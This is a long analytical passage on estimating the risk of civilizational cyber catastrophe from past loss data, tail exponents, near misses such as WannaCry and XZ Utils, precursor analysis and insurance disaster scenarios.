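Johansmeyer acknowledges that his loss figures are rough. He collected 93 estimates from 20 sources, many of them popular articles with titles like "The Top 10 Worst Computer Viruses in History". Ten of the events have only one estimate, or several identical ones that probably share an origin. His only source for the 1998 Chernobyl virus gave a range from $250 million to "several billion", so he chose $1 billion before adjusting for inflation and called the choice "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". His values for several of the largest events follow those of mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear about cyberterrorism. His summary by category adds up to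 about $378 billion, some $22 billion more than the total for the individual events.

He concludes that cyber losses are manageable. Natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone, not far short of his total for 27 years of cyber events. The worst cyber year, 2003, cost a little over $130 billion, and societies regularly absorb larger losses from storms and earthquakes. He therefore recommends spending more on recovery and relying less on deterrence, much as Odlyzko does. He accepts that a far more extreme event remains possible, but thinks the data give little reason to expect a devastating one.

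The comparison is good evidence against the claim that cyberattacks are already ruining the world economy. Any errors in the loss figures are probably overestimates, which would strengthen this conclusion, because security vendors and journalists both benefit from reporting large losses.

Past costs are a weaker guide to how natural disasters and cyber events compare at the extremes, because the two kinds of loss probably have different tails. With a tail exponent of 1.5, a flood ten times as costly is about 32 times as rare. With an exponent of 0.8, a cyber event ten times as costly is only about six times as rare. Natural disasters could therefore cost far more than cyber events in nearly every year and still be less likely to cause a loss of a size neither has yet reached.

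### Extrapolating to a trillion dollars

Johansmeyer's figures can show how reliable such an extrapolation is. The fits below are this report's own, calculated from his 2025-dollar estimates. They give the expected frequency of events costing more than $1 trillion, about 14 times the cost of the largest event on his list.

The obvious starting point is to use all 24 events with his threshold of $0.8 billion. The Hill estimate is

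α = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/u),

where *n* is the number of events and *xᵢ* is the cost of each one. The logarithms add up to 48.4, so α is 24/48.4, or 0.50. The chance that a major cyber loss event exceeds $1 trillion is then (0.8/1,000)^0.50, or about 2.9%. There were 24 events in the 28 years from 1998 to 2025, so an event of that size should come about once every 40 years.

A statistician could reasonably object that the small events influence the estimate too much. The objection rests on a theorem, explained by Dacorogna and colleagues, that the amounts by which losses exceed a sufficiently high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, even when the losses as a whole do not. The theorem doesn't determine the threshold. If it is too low, ordinary losses distort the estimated tail, but raising it far enough to exclude them may leave very little data. Small events also attract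 less publicity, so the list may well be missing some, which would make the tail look fatter than it is. Raising the threshold to $10 billion leaves ten events, doubles the exponent, and lengthens the wait to about 300 years.

Another possible objection is that the worms of 2003 are too old to be relevant. With the original threshold but only the events since 2008, eight events remain and the estimated wait is about 800 years.

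| Events used | Number of events | Tail exponent α | Average wait for a $1 trillion event | 95% range for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1998–2025 | 24 | 0.50 | 40 years | 11 to 190 years |
| Above $10 billion only | 10 | 1.03 | 320 years | 27 to 9,000 years |
| Since 2008 only | 8 | 0.82 | 780 years | 28 to 86,000 years |

The estimated waiting times differ by a factor of twenty, although each rests on a defensible choice. The shortest implies a 22% chance of a trillion-dollar event within ten years, and the longest implies a 1.3% chance. They differ so much because a trillion dollars is far larger than the losses in the data. The error in the logarithm of the estimated frequency is the error in α multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between a trillion dollars and those losses, so a modest disagreement about α produces a large one about frequency.

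The data do little to settle the matter. The three ranges in the last column overlap between 28 and 190 years, even though they allow only for sampling error in α. Errors in the loss estimates add to the uncertainty. One source puts MyDoom's original cost as low as $4 billion, while Johansmeyer chose $38 billion. Using the lower figure would drop MyDoom below the $10 billion threshold and roughly double the wait in that row, to about 650 years.

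The shortest estimated wait may be too short. The fit to all 24 events implies that about two of them should have cost more than $100 billion, and none did. That could easily be luck, since there would be about an 11% chance of seeing none even if the fit were right, but it is consistent with the suspicion that the tail gets thinner for the largest losses.

A newer estimate also suggests a longer wait. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, looked for smaller events like those on Johansmeyer's list. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into isolated losses and losses with a shared cause, and found more than 150 multi-victim events. A manual check of 600 claims found four that the model had mislabelled.

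Insurance claims don't cover an event's full cost, because policies exclude losses below a deductible and above a limit. The team therefore ranked events by their number of victims, adjusting for how many claims it had from each year. The four of Johansmeyer's events that fell within the period were all among the ten with the most victims, so victim counts are at least a rough guide to cost.

Henderson and colleagues found a power law plausible, with events becoming five to seven times rarer for each tenfold increase in size (an exponent between 0.7 and 0.85). They expect an event 100 times the size of the largest from 2020 to 2024 about once every 206 years. It would cost $100 billion to $250 billion, which they call catastrophic but not extraordinary by insurance standards. If the same pattern holds up to $1 trillion, a loss that large would occur very roughly once every 600 to 1,300 years,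 close to the estimate from the events since 2008.

The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates are not fully independent because both describe the same recent period. Henderson and colleagues also had only five years of claims, and they accept that events with equal numbers of victims can differ tenfold in cost. "Plausible" here means that their test did not reject a power law, which does not show that the same law holds at a hundred times the size.

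### From a trillion dollars to collapse

Losing a trillion dollars, less than 1% of what the world produces in a year, would hurt but would not cripple organised society across many countries. Suppose instead that a civilizational cyber catastrophe means a loss of $100 trillion, a little under one year of world output. The fit to all 24 events then gives a wait of about 400 years, and the fit to events above $10 billion gives about 36,000 years. The estimates now differ by a factor of ninety because both extrapolate to a loss some 1,400 times larger than any in the data. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show which estimate is better, since both rates are far below the 7.9% bound.

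Money also becomes a poor measure of harm at that scale. A country could lose a year's output over several decades without people noticing much, or lose far less in a month and have its food supply collapse. Whether the harm lasts depends on which systems fail together and how soon people can restart them, and the dollar losses from past incidents don't measure either.

Extrapolation also assumes that the same process produces both small and large events. That is reasonable for earthquakes, where the same kind of fault can slip a little or a lot, but less obviously true of attacks, because people choose them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a simple model with two kinds of attacker to illustrate this. Attackers who want money cause limited damage at the edges of the financial system, while those who want to do harm strike the shared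 infrastructure at its centre.

If destructive attackers cause one loss in 200, and their attacks always do more damage than those of profit-seekers, then they cause all of the worst 0.5% of losses. The average loss in that group depends only on what destructive attackers can do. Profit-seekers cause most recorded incidents, so an analyst who fits a curve to past incidents learns mainly about them, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

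This is a theorem about a model, and it doesn't show that such attackers exist or could succeed. It does show that a fitted tail can overstate or understate the risk of very large losses. Such losses might be rarer than the tail implies because large attacks run into limits, or there might be a separate cluster of much larger losses that no amount of ransomware data would reveal.

### A ceiling on losses

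An optimist can reply that infinite averages are a mathematical artefact, because real losses have a ceiling. A thief cannot steal more records than exist, and a worm cannot disable more computers than are connected. If the ceiling is well below the level of civilizational collapse, losses of this kind cannot reach that level, however fat the tail is below the ceiling.

The breach data support the first part of this reply. Wheatley and colleagues estimate the maximum breach at tens of billions of records, and the curves that fit their data better bend down at the largest sizes. Maillart and Sornette found that an organisation's size limits how much it can lose. But both studies suggest that these limits can rise. In Maillart and Sornette's data, the largest losses grew as organisation size to the power 1.3, so an organisation ten times as large could lose about 20 times as much. Wheatley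 and colleagues expect the maximum breach to grow.

A ceiling on losses makes the average loss finite, but it does not make past averages a reliable guide to it. With the exponent of 0.50 from all 24 events and a ceiling of $1 trillion per event, the true average would be about $29 billion, twice the $14.8 billion average on Johansmeyer's list. With a ceiling of $100 trillion, the true average would be about $290 billion, twenty times the average on the list. The 24 events would look much the same in either case, since none came close to either ceiling.

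Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb addressed the same problem for war in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016). A war cannot kill more people than are alive, but that limit is so far above the usual death toll that the data look unbounded. They stretched the scale mathematically so that the limit moved to infinity, fitted a fat tail to the stretched data, and converted the result back. Using two thousand years of conflicts, they estimated an average toll for large wars considerably higher than the recorded average.

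The upper limit on losses from war is known. To find the limit for cyber losses, an optimist would have to study how power, payments and food supply depend on computers, and how well people can manage when the computers fail. Odlyzko's Humanspace is an argument that this limit is low. It may be a good argument, but its support comes from outside the loss data.

### The quieter years after 2007

Optimists also argue that the danger has already declined. There were 16 major cyber loss events in the ten years from 1998 to 2007 and only eight in the 18 years after that. Johansmeyer suggests that the cyber domain has matured and that this maturity provides security. The number of connected machines grew enormously over the same period, so if the count of events is roughly right, the number of events per machine fell even more steeply.

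Chance alone would rarely produce such a fall. If the rate had been constant and the events independent, each of the 24 would have had a 10-in-28 chance of occurring in the first decade, and the probability of 16 or more doing so would be only 0.2%.

That figure overstates the evidence for a decline, because people chose 2007 as the dividing line after seeing the data. With enough possible dividing lines, one will often look impressive by chance. The most impressive here is the end of 2004, with 14 events in the seven years before it, a result with a 0.05% probability of arising by chance. The record has 27 year-ends where someone could have placed the line, so the probability that chance would produce a fall this striking at any of them is at most 27 × 0.05%, or 1.4%, which is still low enough to be evidence of a real decline.

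The evidence for a decline is weaker if the events came in clusters. Five occurred in 2003 and four in 2001, and the email worms of those years used similar tricks against similar Windows computers, so they were hardly independent. A cruder test counts only the years with at least one major event. Six of the first seven years had one, compared with six of the following 21. The probability of a split at least that lopsided by chance is 1.3%, and after the same correction for choosing the break, the upper limit on that probability is about 35%. So the decline was probably real, but it isn't proven.

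The fall in severity looks even steeper. All eight events that cost more than $16 billion happened before 2008. Under a constant process, the chance of this is about one in 3,800, though here the size cut-off as well as the date was chosen after seeing the data. A bigger worry is that Johansmeyer's values for at least four of the eight follow mi2g's estimates. The later figures come from other sources, including specialist insurance modellers and the White House, so some of the apparent decline may reflect a change in who made the estimates.

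Historians and political scientists have had a very similar argument about the "long peace", the scarcity of large wars between states since 1945. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether this peace shows that the risk of war has changed. He used the sizes and dates of wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to build models in which the risk stays constant. The models produced quiet periods like the one after 1945 often enough that the long peace could be a chance fluctuation. He estimated that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. Cirillo and Taleb, using their much longer record, also found no clear trend in the intervals between large conflicts.

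Clauset argued that large wars are so rare and so variable in size that several quiet decades cannot settle whether the risk of them has fallen. He did not conclude that the peace was an illusion, or that nuclear deterrence, trade and democracy had failed to reduce the risk.

The decline in major cyber losses has statistical support, because these events used to happen once or twice a year, and a fall in something so frequent shows up within a couple of decades. But this supports a decline only for events of the size that became rarer. No trillion-dollar cyber event occurred before 2008, so nobody can observe a decline in them. By the rule of three, ruling out even the estimate of one every 40 years would take about 120 years without one.

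## What near misses and disaster scenarios add

Loss totals record what past events cost, but not how close any of them came to costing far more. A near miss is an event that could have become much worse. A long run of near misses could mean that society's safeguards work or that it has been lucky so far, and these explanations lead to opposite forecasts.

Robin Dillon, who studies decisions under risk at Georgetown University, defines a near miss more narrowly in *Close encounters*, as an event in which someone faced a real prospect of disaster and escaped it by chance, for instance because a hurricane weakened just before it hit a city. She calls a near miss "resilient" if people conclude that the system held and "vulnerable" if they conclude that disaster almost happened. People who lived through the same storm can reach either conclusion.

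Investigators of cyber incidents can often find out which reading is closer to the truth. Backups that restored a hospital's records after one attack will probably work after a similar one, but a mistake in one attacker's code may not recur.

### Twenty-four safe shuttle flights

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas burned through a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. Shuttles had flown 24 times before that without losing a crew. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he criticized the way NASA officials had used those flights as evidence of safety.

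On some earlier shuttle flights, gas had eroded the seals or leaked past them. Officials accepted the same risk on later flights because the earlier ones had succeeded. Feynman objected that the designers had never expected any erosion, so each damaged seal was a warning that the rocket was behaving in a way nobody understood. He compared the officials' reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

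On one flight, a seal eroded to a third of the depth at which one had failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman disagreed, comparing the seal to a bridge beam designed not to crack. If an ordinary load cracks the beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it's still standing.

Feynman still thought history was useful. He approved of a safety officer who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Feynman guessed that careful selection and inspection might bring the rate below one in 100, but not to one in 1,000. NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at one in 100,000.

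The 24 safe flights could hardly settle that dispute. They had a 79% chance if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were right, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. The damaged seals were more informative. Feynman noted that a risk as low as the managers claimed would produce only perfect flights, while a larger risk would show up as troubles and near failures. When the shuttle programme ended in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a little worse than the engineers' estimate.

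Columbia, the other shuttle lost, had a similar history. It broke up on its way home in 2003 after a piece of foam struck it during launch. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, foam had hit the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches, and luck had prevented a disaster each time. A NASA study, *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History*, warns that counting only successes and failures can make a programme with many near misses look more reliable than a consistently healthy one with a single unusual failure.

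Near misses can also support optimism when engineers learn from them. The shuttle's main engines failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but 13 of those failures came in the first half of that time. Feynman wrote that the engineers had studied each failure and probably solved many of the problems. He still thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or about one per 500 missions for each engine.

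### Why near misses make people bolder

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space project. Each participant read about a mission that succeeded, failed, or was saved only by luck. Both groups rated the manager of the lucky mission much like the manager of the successful one.

In another experiment, published by Dillon and Tinsley, participants operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on through a likely dust storm. All of them knew that a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels, but only one group read about earlier near misses, in which the rover had come through storms unharmed. About three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others. People who had read about the near misses were more comfortable taking the same risk.

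Expertise offers little protection against complacency after a near miss. In a 2011 study described in a Newswise press release, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin of George Mason University asked members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters how much flood insurance to buy and whether to evacuate before a hurricane. In both groups, people who had escaped earlier damage by luck bought less insurance, sometimes none, and were less willing to leave.

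The way people describe a near miss changes its effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) examined when near misses lead to complacency and when they lead to action, using cases such as an oil rig in the path of a storm. Dillon reports that drawing attention to the harm an event almost caused counteracts the false reassurance. Even then, people seem to take only about as many precautions as those who never heard of a near miss.

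These experiments show that people relax after a near miss even when they have learned nothing new about the risk. The rover's operators had no reason to relax, because the instructions had fixed the risk at 40%. Near misses can still be good news when the true risk is unknown, as it is outside a laboratory. If the 40% had been an engineer's guess, crossing three storms safely would have been about four times as probable under a risk of 5% as under a risk of 40%, so a sensible operator would have lowered the estimate. But the experiments are a good reason to distrust the feeling of safety that follows a cyber scare.

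### What stopped four cyber incidents

WannaCry reached computers in 150 countries in May 2017 and forced British hospitals to cancel operations. It stopped spreading widely within hours because Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found an unregistered web address in its code and registered it. The program checked that address and shut down if it received an answer. Hutchins had registered the address to track the outbreak and didn't know that doing so would slow the spread.

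That was mostly chance. The attackers had left an off switch in their program, and someone happened to find it on the first day. But there were also fewer possible victims because Microsoft had released a patch for the underlying flaw two months earlier, and the machines that had installed it were safe. Eling thinks the attack could have been far worse if it had spread slightly faster or hit a broader range of systems (*The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*).

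NotPetya had no such switch. Russian attackers released it in June 2017 through an update to accounting software popular in Ukraine, and it got into multinational companies that did business there. It spread quickly inside the networks it reached but didn't search the whole Internet for new victims as WannaCry had. The attackers' choices therefore limited the damage more than anything the defenders did, and another attacker could choose differently.

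The Danish shipping company Maersk lost almost every copy of the data that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Employees kept cargo moving by hand during the recovery. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company rebuilt its systems in ten days, during which its volumes fell by only 20%. Odlyzko could fairly cite the manual work and the ten-day rebuild as evidence for Humanspace, although the copy in Ghana survived by luck.

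The XZ Utils backdoor did almost no damage. XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files, included in most versions of the Linux operating system, which runs much of the Internet. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the trust of the program's volunteer maintainer, then added a hidden way into other people's computers. In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why logging in to a test machine took about half a second too long.

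By then the backdoor had reached trial versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most organisations use. That delay was a deliberate safeguard, which lets Linux distributors test new code before releasing it widely. Freund could also trace the problem because the program's code was public. But nobody had designed a test that would catch this backdoor, and Freund said that finding it had required many coincidences. It's also unclear what the discovery prevented. If the backdoor's owner was a spy, it would probably have led to years of quiet espionage rather than a collapse.

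In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, technicians repaired many of the machines by hand, and the company reported about 99% of its Windows systems back online ten days later. People planned and carried out that recovery, so it counts as evidence for safeguards. But the fault only stopped computers from starting, and no attacker was involved. An update that erased data could have spread just as far in those 78 minutes, and an attacker might have kept interfering with the repairs.

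These cases give stronger evidence of competent recovery than of reliable containment. Maersk and CrowdStrike's customers repaired their systems through organised work, whereas containment depended on lucky discoveries by Hutchins and Freund. An optimist can reasonably reply that thousands of curious people examine software every day, so it's no accident that one of them usually finds something, and that attackers will make mistakes regularly, as Odlyzko expects. But four famous cases can't show how often such discoveries come in time.

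### From near misses to an annual rate

Engineers in dangerous industries have a formal way of learning from near misses, called precursor analysis. A precursor is an event that could be the start of a disaster. The expected rate of disasters is

catastrophe rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor escalates.

The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) covers the history of the best-known example, the US nuclear regulator's Accident Sequence Precursor Program. When something goes wrong at a reactor, the program's analysts calculate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail too.

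As an invented example, suppose a plant loses its outside power once every 20 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start once in 50 attempts. If the generators fail independently, both fail once in 2,500 attempts, and the plant loses all power once every 50,000 years. If a common cause, such as a flood, also disables both generators in one outside power loss out of 200, the plant loses all power about once every 3,700 years. Engineers can make either estimate without waiting for a disaster, but they need to know how the generators work and what could disable them together.

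Johansmeyer's 24 major cyber loss events are the obvious precursors to a cyber catastrophe. They occurred over 28 years, or about 0.86 a year. None escalated, so the upper bound of about 12% on each event's chance of becoming a civilizational catastrophe still applies. Multiplying that by 0.86 gives an upper bound of about 10% a year.

That is no better than ignoring the events. A plain count of zero catastrophes gives a bound of 10.7% a year for the same 28 years, and 7.9% for the full 38. The near misses add nothing because their number cancels out, just as the number of attacks cancels out when someone counts billions of them.

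The cancellation also means that the definition of a precursor hardly affects the annual bound. In *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026), Johansmeyer explains that setting his threshold at $800 million instead of $1 billion added two events to the list. Without those two, the limit on the chance of escalation per event rises to about 13%, but the annual bound stays at 10%. Henderson and colleagues found more than 150 multi-victim events in insurance claims, which would limit the chance of escalation to about 2% per event. But those events occurred over only five years, so the annual bound is about 60%.

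Precursors become useful for estimating the risk of catastrophe when the chance that one escalates can be estimated from something other than counts of past events. If a study of how societies depend on computers showed that one in 1,000 major cyber loss events would escalate, the annual rate of catastrophe would be about 0.09%, or roughly an 8% chance over a century. If the figure were one in 100, the chance over a century would be 58%. The list of 24 events doesn't provide enough evidence to distinguish between these two figures.

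One way to estimate the chance of escalation is to divide it into steps. A cyber event would have to spread across many countries, stop essential services, defeat the manual alternatives, and last longer than stocks of food, fuel and medicine. If each step had a one-in-ten chance once the previous one had happened, one event in 10,000 would escalate. But if one event in 100 had a cause that defeated every safeguard together, perhaps a war in which an enemy kept attacking repair workers, the chance of escalation would rise to about one in 100.

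Near misses do provide evidence about some of these steps. NotPetya showed that a large shipping company could work by hand for ten days, and the records of other victims could show how often companies manage this. None of the four incidents tested whether whole countries could work by hand for months while their suppliers were struggling too.

A mechanism-based estimate also needs a complete count of precursors. If researchers miss half of them, the calculated catastrophe rate will be half what it should be. The National Academies volume discusses "blind spots" in reporting systems that leave out many near misses. The XZ Utils backdoor would not appear on a list of expensive events, because Freund found it before it caused large losses.

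The questions for future research in Johansmeyer's slides include why losses have stayed relatively low and whether their steep fall since 2008 can last. Convincing answers would help greatly in estimating the chance of escalation.

### Can disaster scenarios supply the missing number?

Insurers and academics have tried to describe what escalation would look like. Several of their scenarios project losses far larger than those from any real cyber event, and some include probabilities. But those probabilities are mostly assumptions, so they can't serve the same purpose as the reactor analysts' calculations.

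*Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario* (Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) describes an imagined insider at a company whose database software has half the world market. The insider hides malicious code in a routine upgrade. For 15 months the code introduces small errors into customers' data and damages their backups, until people stop trusting computers. The University of Cambridge team estimated that this would cost the world economy $4.5 trillion over five years (8% of one year's world output), or $15 trillion (26%) in the most extreme version.

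Ruffle and colleagues put the chance of an event this severe at about one in 100 a year. They got that figure by asking experts, and describe it as "not rigorously determined". It was also partly chosen in advance. The Cambridge centre selected its scenarios for other threats, such as pandemics and financial crises, at roughly the same probability so that companies could prepare for comparable shocks. The 1% is therefore closer to a specification for the exercise than to a result, and Ruffle and colleagues say clearly that the scenario is not a prediction.

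The figure can't be corrected from the historical record either. At 1% a year, there would be an 89% chance of no such event from 2014 to 2026. Extrapolating the power-law fits of Johansmeyer's events to a loss of $4.5 trillion gives waits of about 85 to 2,700 years. The Cambridge estimate falls near the pessimistic end of that range, though the comparison is loose because lost output and direct costs are different measures.

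The following year, the same centre worked with Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, on a scenario in which attackers damage 50 generators and cut power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States. The estimated cost ranged from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. Lloyd's considered the attack improbable but technically possible, and placed it within the one-in-200-year range of events that insurers must be able to survive. That range is a standard for how much capital an insurer should hold, not an estimate based on the failure rates of generators and safeguards.

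In 2023, Lloyd's published a scenario in which a cyberattack on a major payments system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years. That figure is a weighted average of three versions of the scenario, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. It estimates how bad such an attack might be, not the expected loss, which would also depend on how likely the attack is.

Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, and two co-authors got much less alarming results when they applied one economic model to six extreme scenarios drawn from earlier studies. An analyst specifies how much of an industry stops working and how quickly it recovers, and the model calculates the effect on industries that depend on it. The largest estimated loss, from an attack on American hospitals, was $62 billion, or 0.3% of American output. A coordinated attack on several industries cost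 at most about $47 billion, and failures of a major cloud provider cost at most $1.26 billion.

Eling concludes that insurers could generally cover losses of this size, since they have handled comparable natural disasters. That is fair evidence against the idea that every failure of an important network would set off an uncontrollable chain of others. But he doesn't attach probabilities to the six scenarios, and his estimate for the hospital attack varies tenfold depending on what he assumes about disruption and recovery. As a share of the affected economy, his largest loss is also less than a twenty-fifth of the smallest Cambridge one. Eling complains that most existing scenarios are hard to compare because their methods, assumptions and scope differ.

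Specialists designed these scenarios to be extreme, yet even the worst involve recessions and blackouts rather than a civilizational catastrophe. This offers limited reassurance, because a model can't test whether society would recover if recovery is one of its inputs. Eling's telecommunications scenario, for example, assumes that service returns in about a week, so the calculation can't show whether engineers would actually need three months.

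Feynman found the same weakness in a NASA formula for seal erosion, which analysts had fitted to scattered data without understanding the physics. He wrote: "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" He preferred the usual method of building aircraft engines, in which engineers test the materials, then the parts, then the whole engine. The equivalent for cyber risk would be to measure how long a power company takes to restart its network from a complete shutdown, or how many days a hospital can treat patients using paper records. These tests wouldn't produce a probability of collapse on their own, but scenario writers could use measured recovery times instead of assumed ones.

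## Whether past attackers, defences and dependence on computers resemble future ones

Recovery times measured in past attacks go out of date as companies' dependence on computers changes. In January 2003, the SQL Slammer worm infected nearly every vulnerable machine on the Internet in under ten minutes. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls that the investment bank where he worked on security cut off its Internet access for a week while staff patched the flaw. The bank lost millions of dollars but carried on. Many companies would now struggle to work without Internet access for a week, because their files and even their login systems are on other companies' computers.

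The lack of a catastrophe so far is a good guide to the future only if whatever prevented one persists. Ciaran Martin thinks the world has avoided catastrophe because people have not left human safety wholly to computers, because only a few capable and calculating actors hold the most destructive tools, and because defenders can use the same tools as attackers. He was writing about AI, and of these three conditions he worries most about the small number of capable actors.

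### Two worlds with the same record

For deliberate attacks, the annual rate of civilizational catastrophe is

annual rate = capable actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds.

An attempt here means a serious effort to cause such a catastrophe, and it succeeds if the catastrophe happens. Accidents like the CrowdStrike outage would need a separate term. The absence of a catastrophe so far is evidence about the product of the three factors, and very different factors can have the same product. The figures below are invented.

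| | Rare attempts that usually succeed | Frequent attempts that rarely succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | 5 | 5 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| Chance of success | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Annual rate | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Chance of 38 clean years | 83% | 83% |
| Annual rate if every actor tried once a year | 2.5 | 0.05 |

In the left-hand world, society is fragile but hostile actors hold back, each attempting a catastrophic attack only once in 500 years. In the right-hand world, society is sturdier, and each actor tries once a decade but nearly always fails. Thirty-eight years without a catastrophe are equally probable in both worlds, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. But if every actor began trying once a year, a catastrophe would be expected about every five months in the fragile world and about every 20 years in the sturdier one.

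If just one more actor joined the existing five and tried once a year, while the others behaved as before, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 40% in the fragile world and 1.5% in the sturdy one.

Evidence of failed attempts could distinguish the sturdy world from the fragile one, which the clean record can't do. Over 38 years, the sturdy world should have seen about 19 failed attempts and the fragile world probably none. As far as outsiders know, nobody has made a serious attempt to cripple many countries through their computers. If outsiders would notice one failed attempt in ten, the lack of known attempts favours the fragile world by about six to one. If they would notice only one in a hundred, which is plausible when governments keep such things secret, the ratio falls to 1.2. A third possibility is that attempts are both rare and very unlikely to succeed, in which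 case the true rate is far below 0.005. An optimist needs evidence for that from outside the record, and Martin's conditions are a reasonable place to look.

### Safety that does not depend on computers

Martin argues that hackers can easily cause mayhem in transport but not mass casualties, though he treats healthcare as the exception. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, airlines cancelled many flights, but every plane already in the air landed safely because pilots had backup communications with controllers and could fly manually. Similarly, trains should stop when the signals fail.

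These examples are good evidence that a computer failure need not kill anyone on the day it happens, but weaker evidence about a long failure. A manual procedure that lands the planes already in the air does not keep an airline running for three months, and if trains stay stopped long enough, the cities that depend on them run short of goods. The 2023 failure was also an accident, so nobody was attacking the backups at the same time.

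Martin thinks that whether this protection lasts is a matter of choice, and he finds the signs encouraging. Ten years ago, people predicted that human drivers would be off the roads by now, but they are still driving because regulators and the public wanted proof of safety first. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review by American experts, is less encouraging. It describes companies building AI into health care, energy, transport and finance, and says the United States depends far more on digital infrastructure than it did 25 years ago. Both accounts could be right, since a society could keep human pilots in its planes while losing the clerks who knew how to run a warehouse on paper.

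### Low hazard or successful effort?

Precautions make a clean record hard to interpret, because a well-managed danger and an imaginary one can look the same afterwards. The best-known example is the Year 2000 problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several years finding and repairing them, at a cost commonly estimated in the hundreds of billions of dollars. On 1 January 2000, scattered faults appeared, most of them minor.

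Sceptics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, because countries such as Italy and Russia had prepared much less and also avoided serious trouble. People who had done the repairs replied that the faults were real, since they had set clocks forward in tests and watched programs fail. They added that less prepared countries often relied less on computers, and also received corrected software from the same international suppliers.

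The tests settle whether the faults existed, but not whether the failures would have combined into something much worse than a month of disruption. The comparison between countries is the sceptics' best evidence, and it suggests that the most thorough programmes added little extra safety. But it can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, because no country was in that position.

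The same dispute applies to cybersecurity. Odlyzko observes that organisations left cheap protections unused for decades and relied on improvised security, which suggests that the hazard was low. Healey's history suggests instead that defensive effort reduced the danger. The costly worms of 1999 to 2004 mostly exploited the same weaknesses in the same Microsoft software. Under pressure from customers and policymakers, Microsoft stopped developing new Windows features and spent two months retraining 8,500 employees to write secure code. Such worms became rarer afterwards.

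That timing fits the fall in major cyber loss events after 2004, but Healey also attributes the change to criminals and intelligence agencies becoming more professional in the mid-2000s and turning to quiet intrusions that made money or collected secrets. If better software stopped the worms, they should stay rare while it stays good, but if attackers gave them up because they preferred other intrusions, the worms could return when those preferences change.

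Isolation is another precaution that leaves little trace in the statistics. If a power plant keeps its controls off the Internet, the attacks it avoids never appear in a list of incidents. Someone who later connects the controls to save money may take the plant's spotless history as evidence that doing so is safe. This is why it matters in practice whether low hazard or defensive effort explains the record. Both explanations can lead to the same forecast as long as the effort continues, but cutting the budget is safe only if the hazard is low.

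### Does adaptation need a warning?

Programmers making the Year 2000 repairs knew the exact date of the danger many years ahead and could rehearse it, an advantage that no defender against attackers can count on. Microsoft had no such date, but several years of costly worms forced it to change, and the damage was mild enough that Microsoft and its customers still could. The National Academies review describes a similar sequence across the industry, in which major incidents led to secure programming methods, a cybersecurity profession, reporting rules and cyber insurance.

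This kind of learning works when small disasters come before large ones and leave enough time to respond. The clean record shows that events have followed this order so far, but it doesn't guarantee that they always will. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, said in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that people can't just wait for things to go wrong and then correct them, because "it can go really, very wrong". Bruce Schneier, interviewed for the same article, was calmer, saying that defenders usually respond quickly to a new kind of attack once they have seen how it works.

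Healey's figures suggest that defenders have less time to patch flaws before attacks begin. Five years ago, about ten months passed between the announcement of a flaw and the first confirmed attack using it. He now puts the gap at three hours. Organisations take 243 days on average to install a patch, so an average organisation would once have finished before the first attack but is now exposed for nearly all of that time. This comparison slightly overstates the exposure, because the first attack anywhere in the world seldom hits a given organisation, and a sensible organisation patches its most exposed machines first. Still, a change from months to hours is hard to reconcile with stationarity.

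### Why criminals leave most weaknesses alone

Most attackers want money, which largely explains why so much insecure software has led to so little damage. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) points out that most of the two billion Internet users would never receive any attacker's sustained attention, because even if there were two million attackers, users would outnumber them by 1,000 to one. The usual textbook model, in which a determined attacker tries one method after another until something works and the defender has to block them all, therefore can't describe these users' experience.

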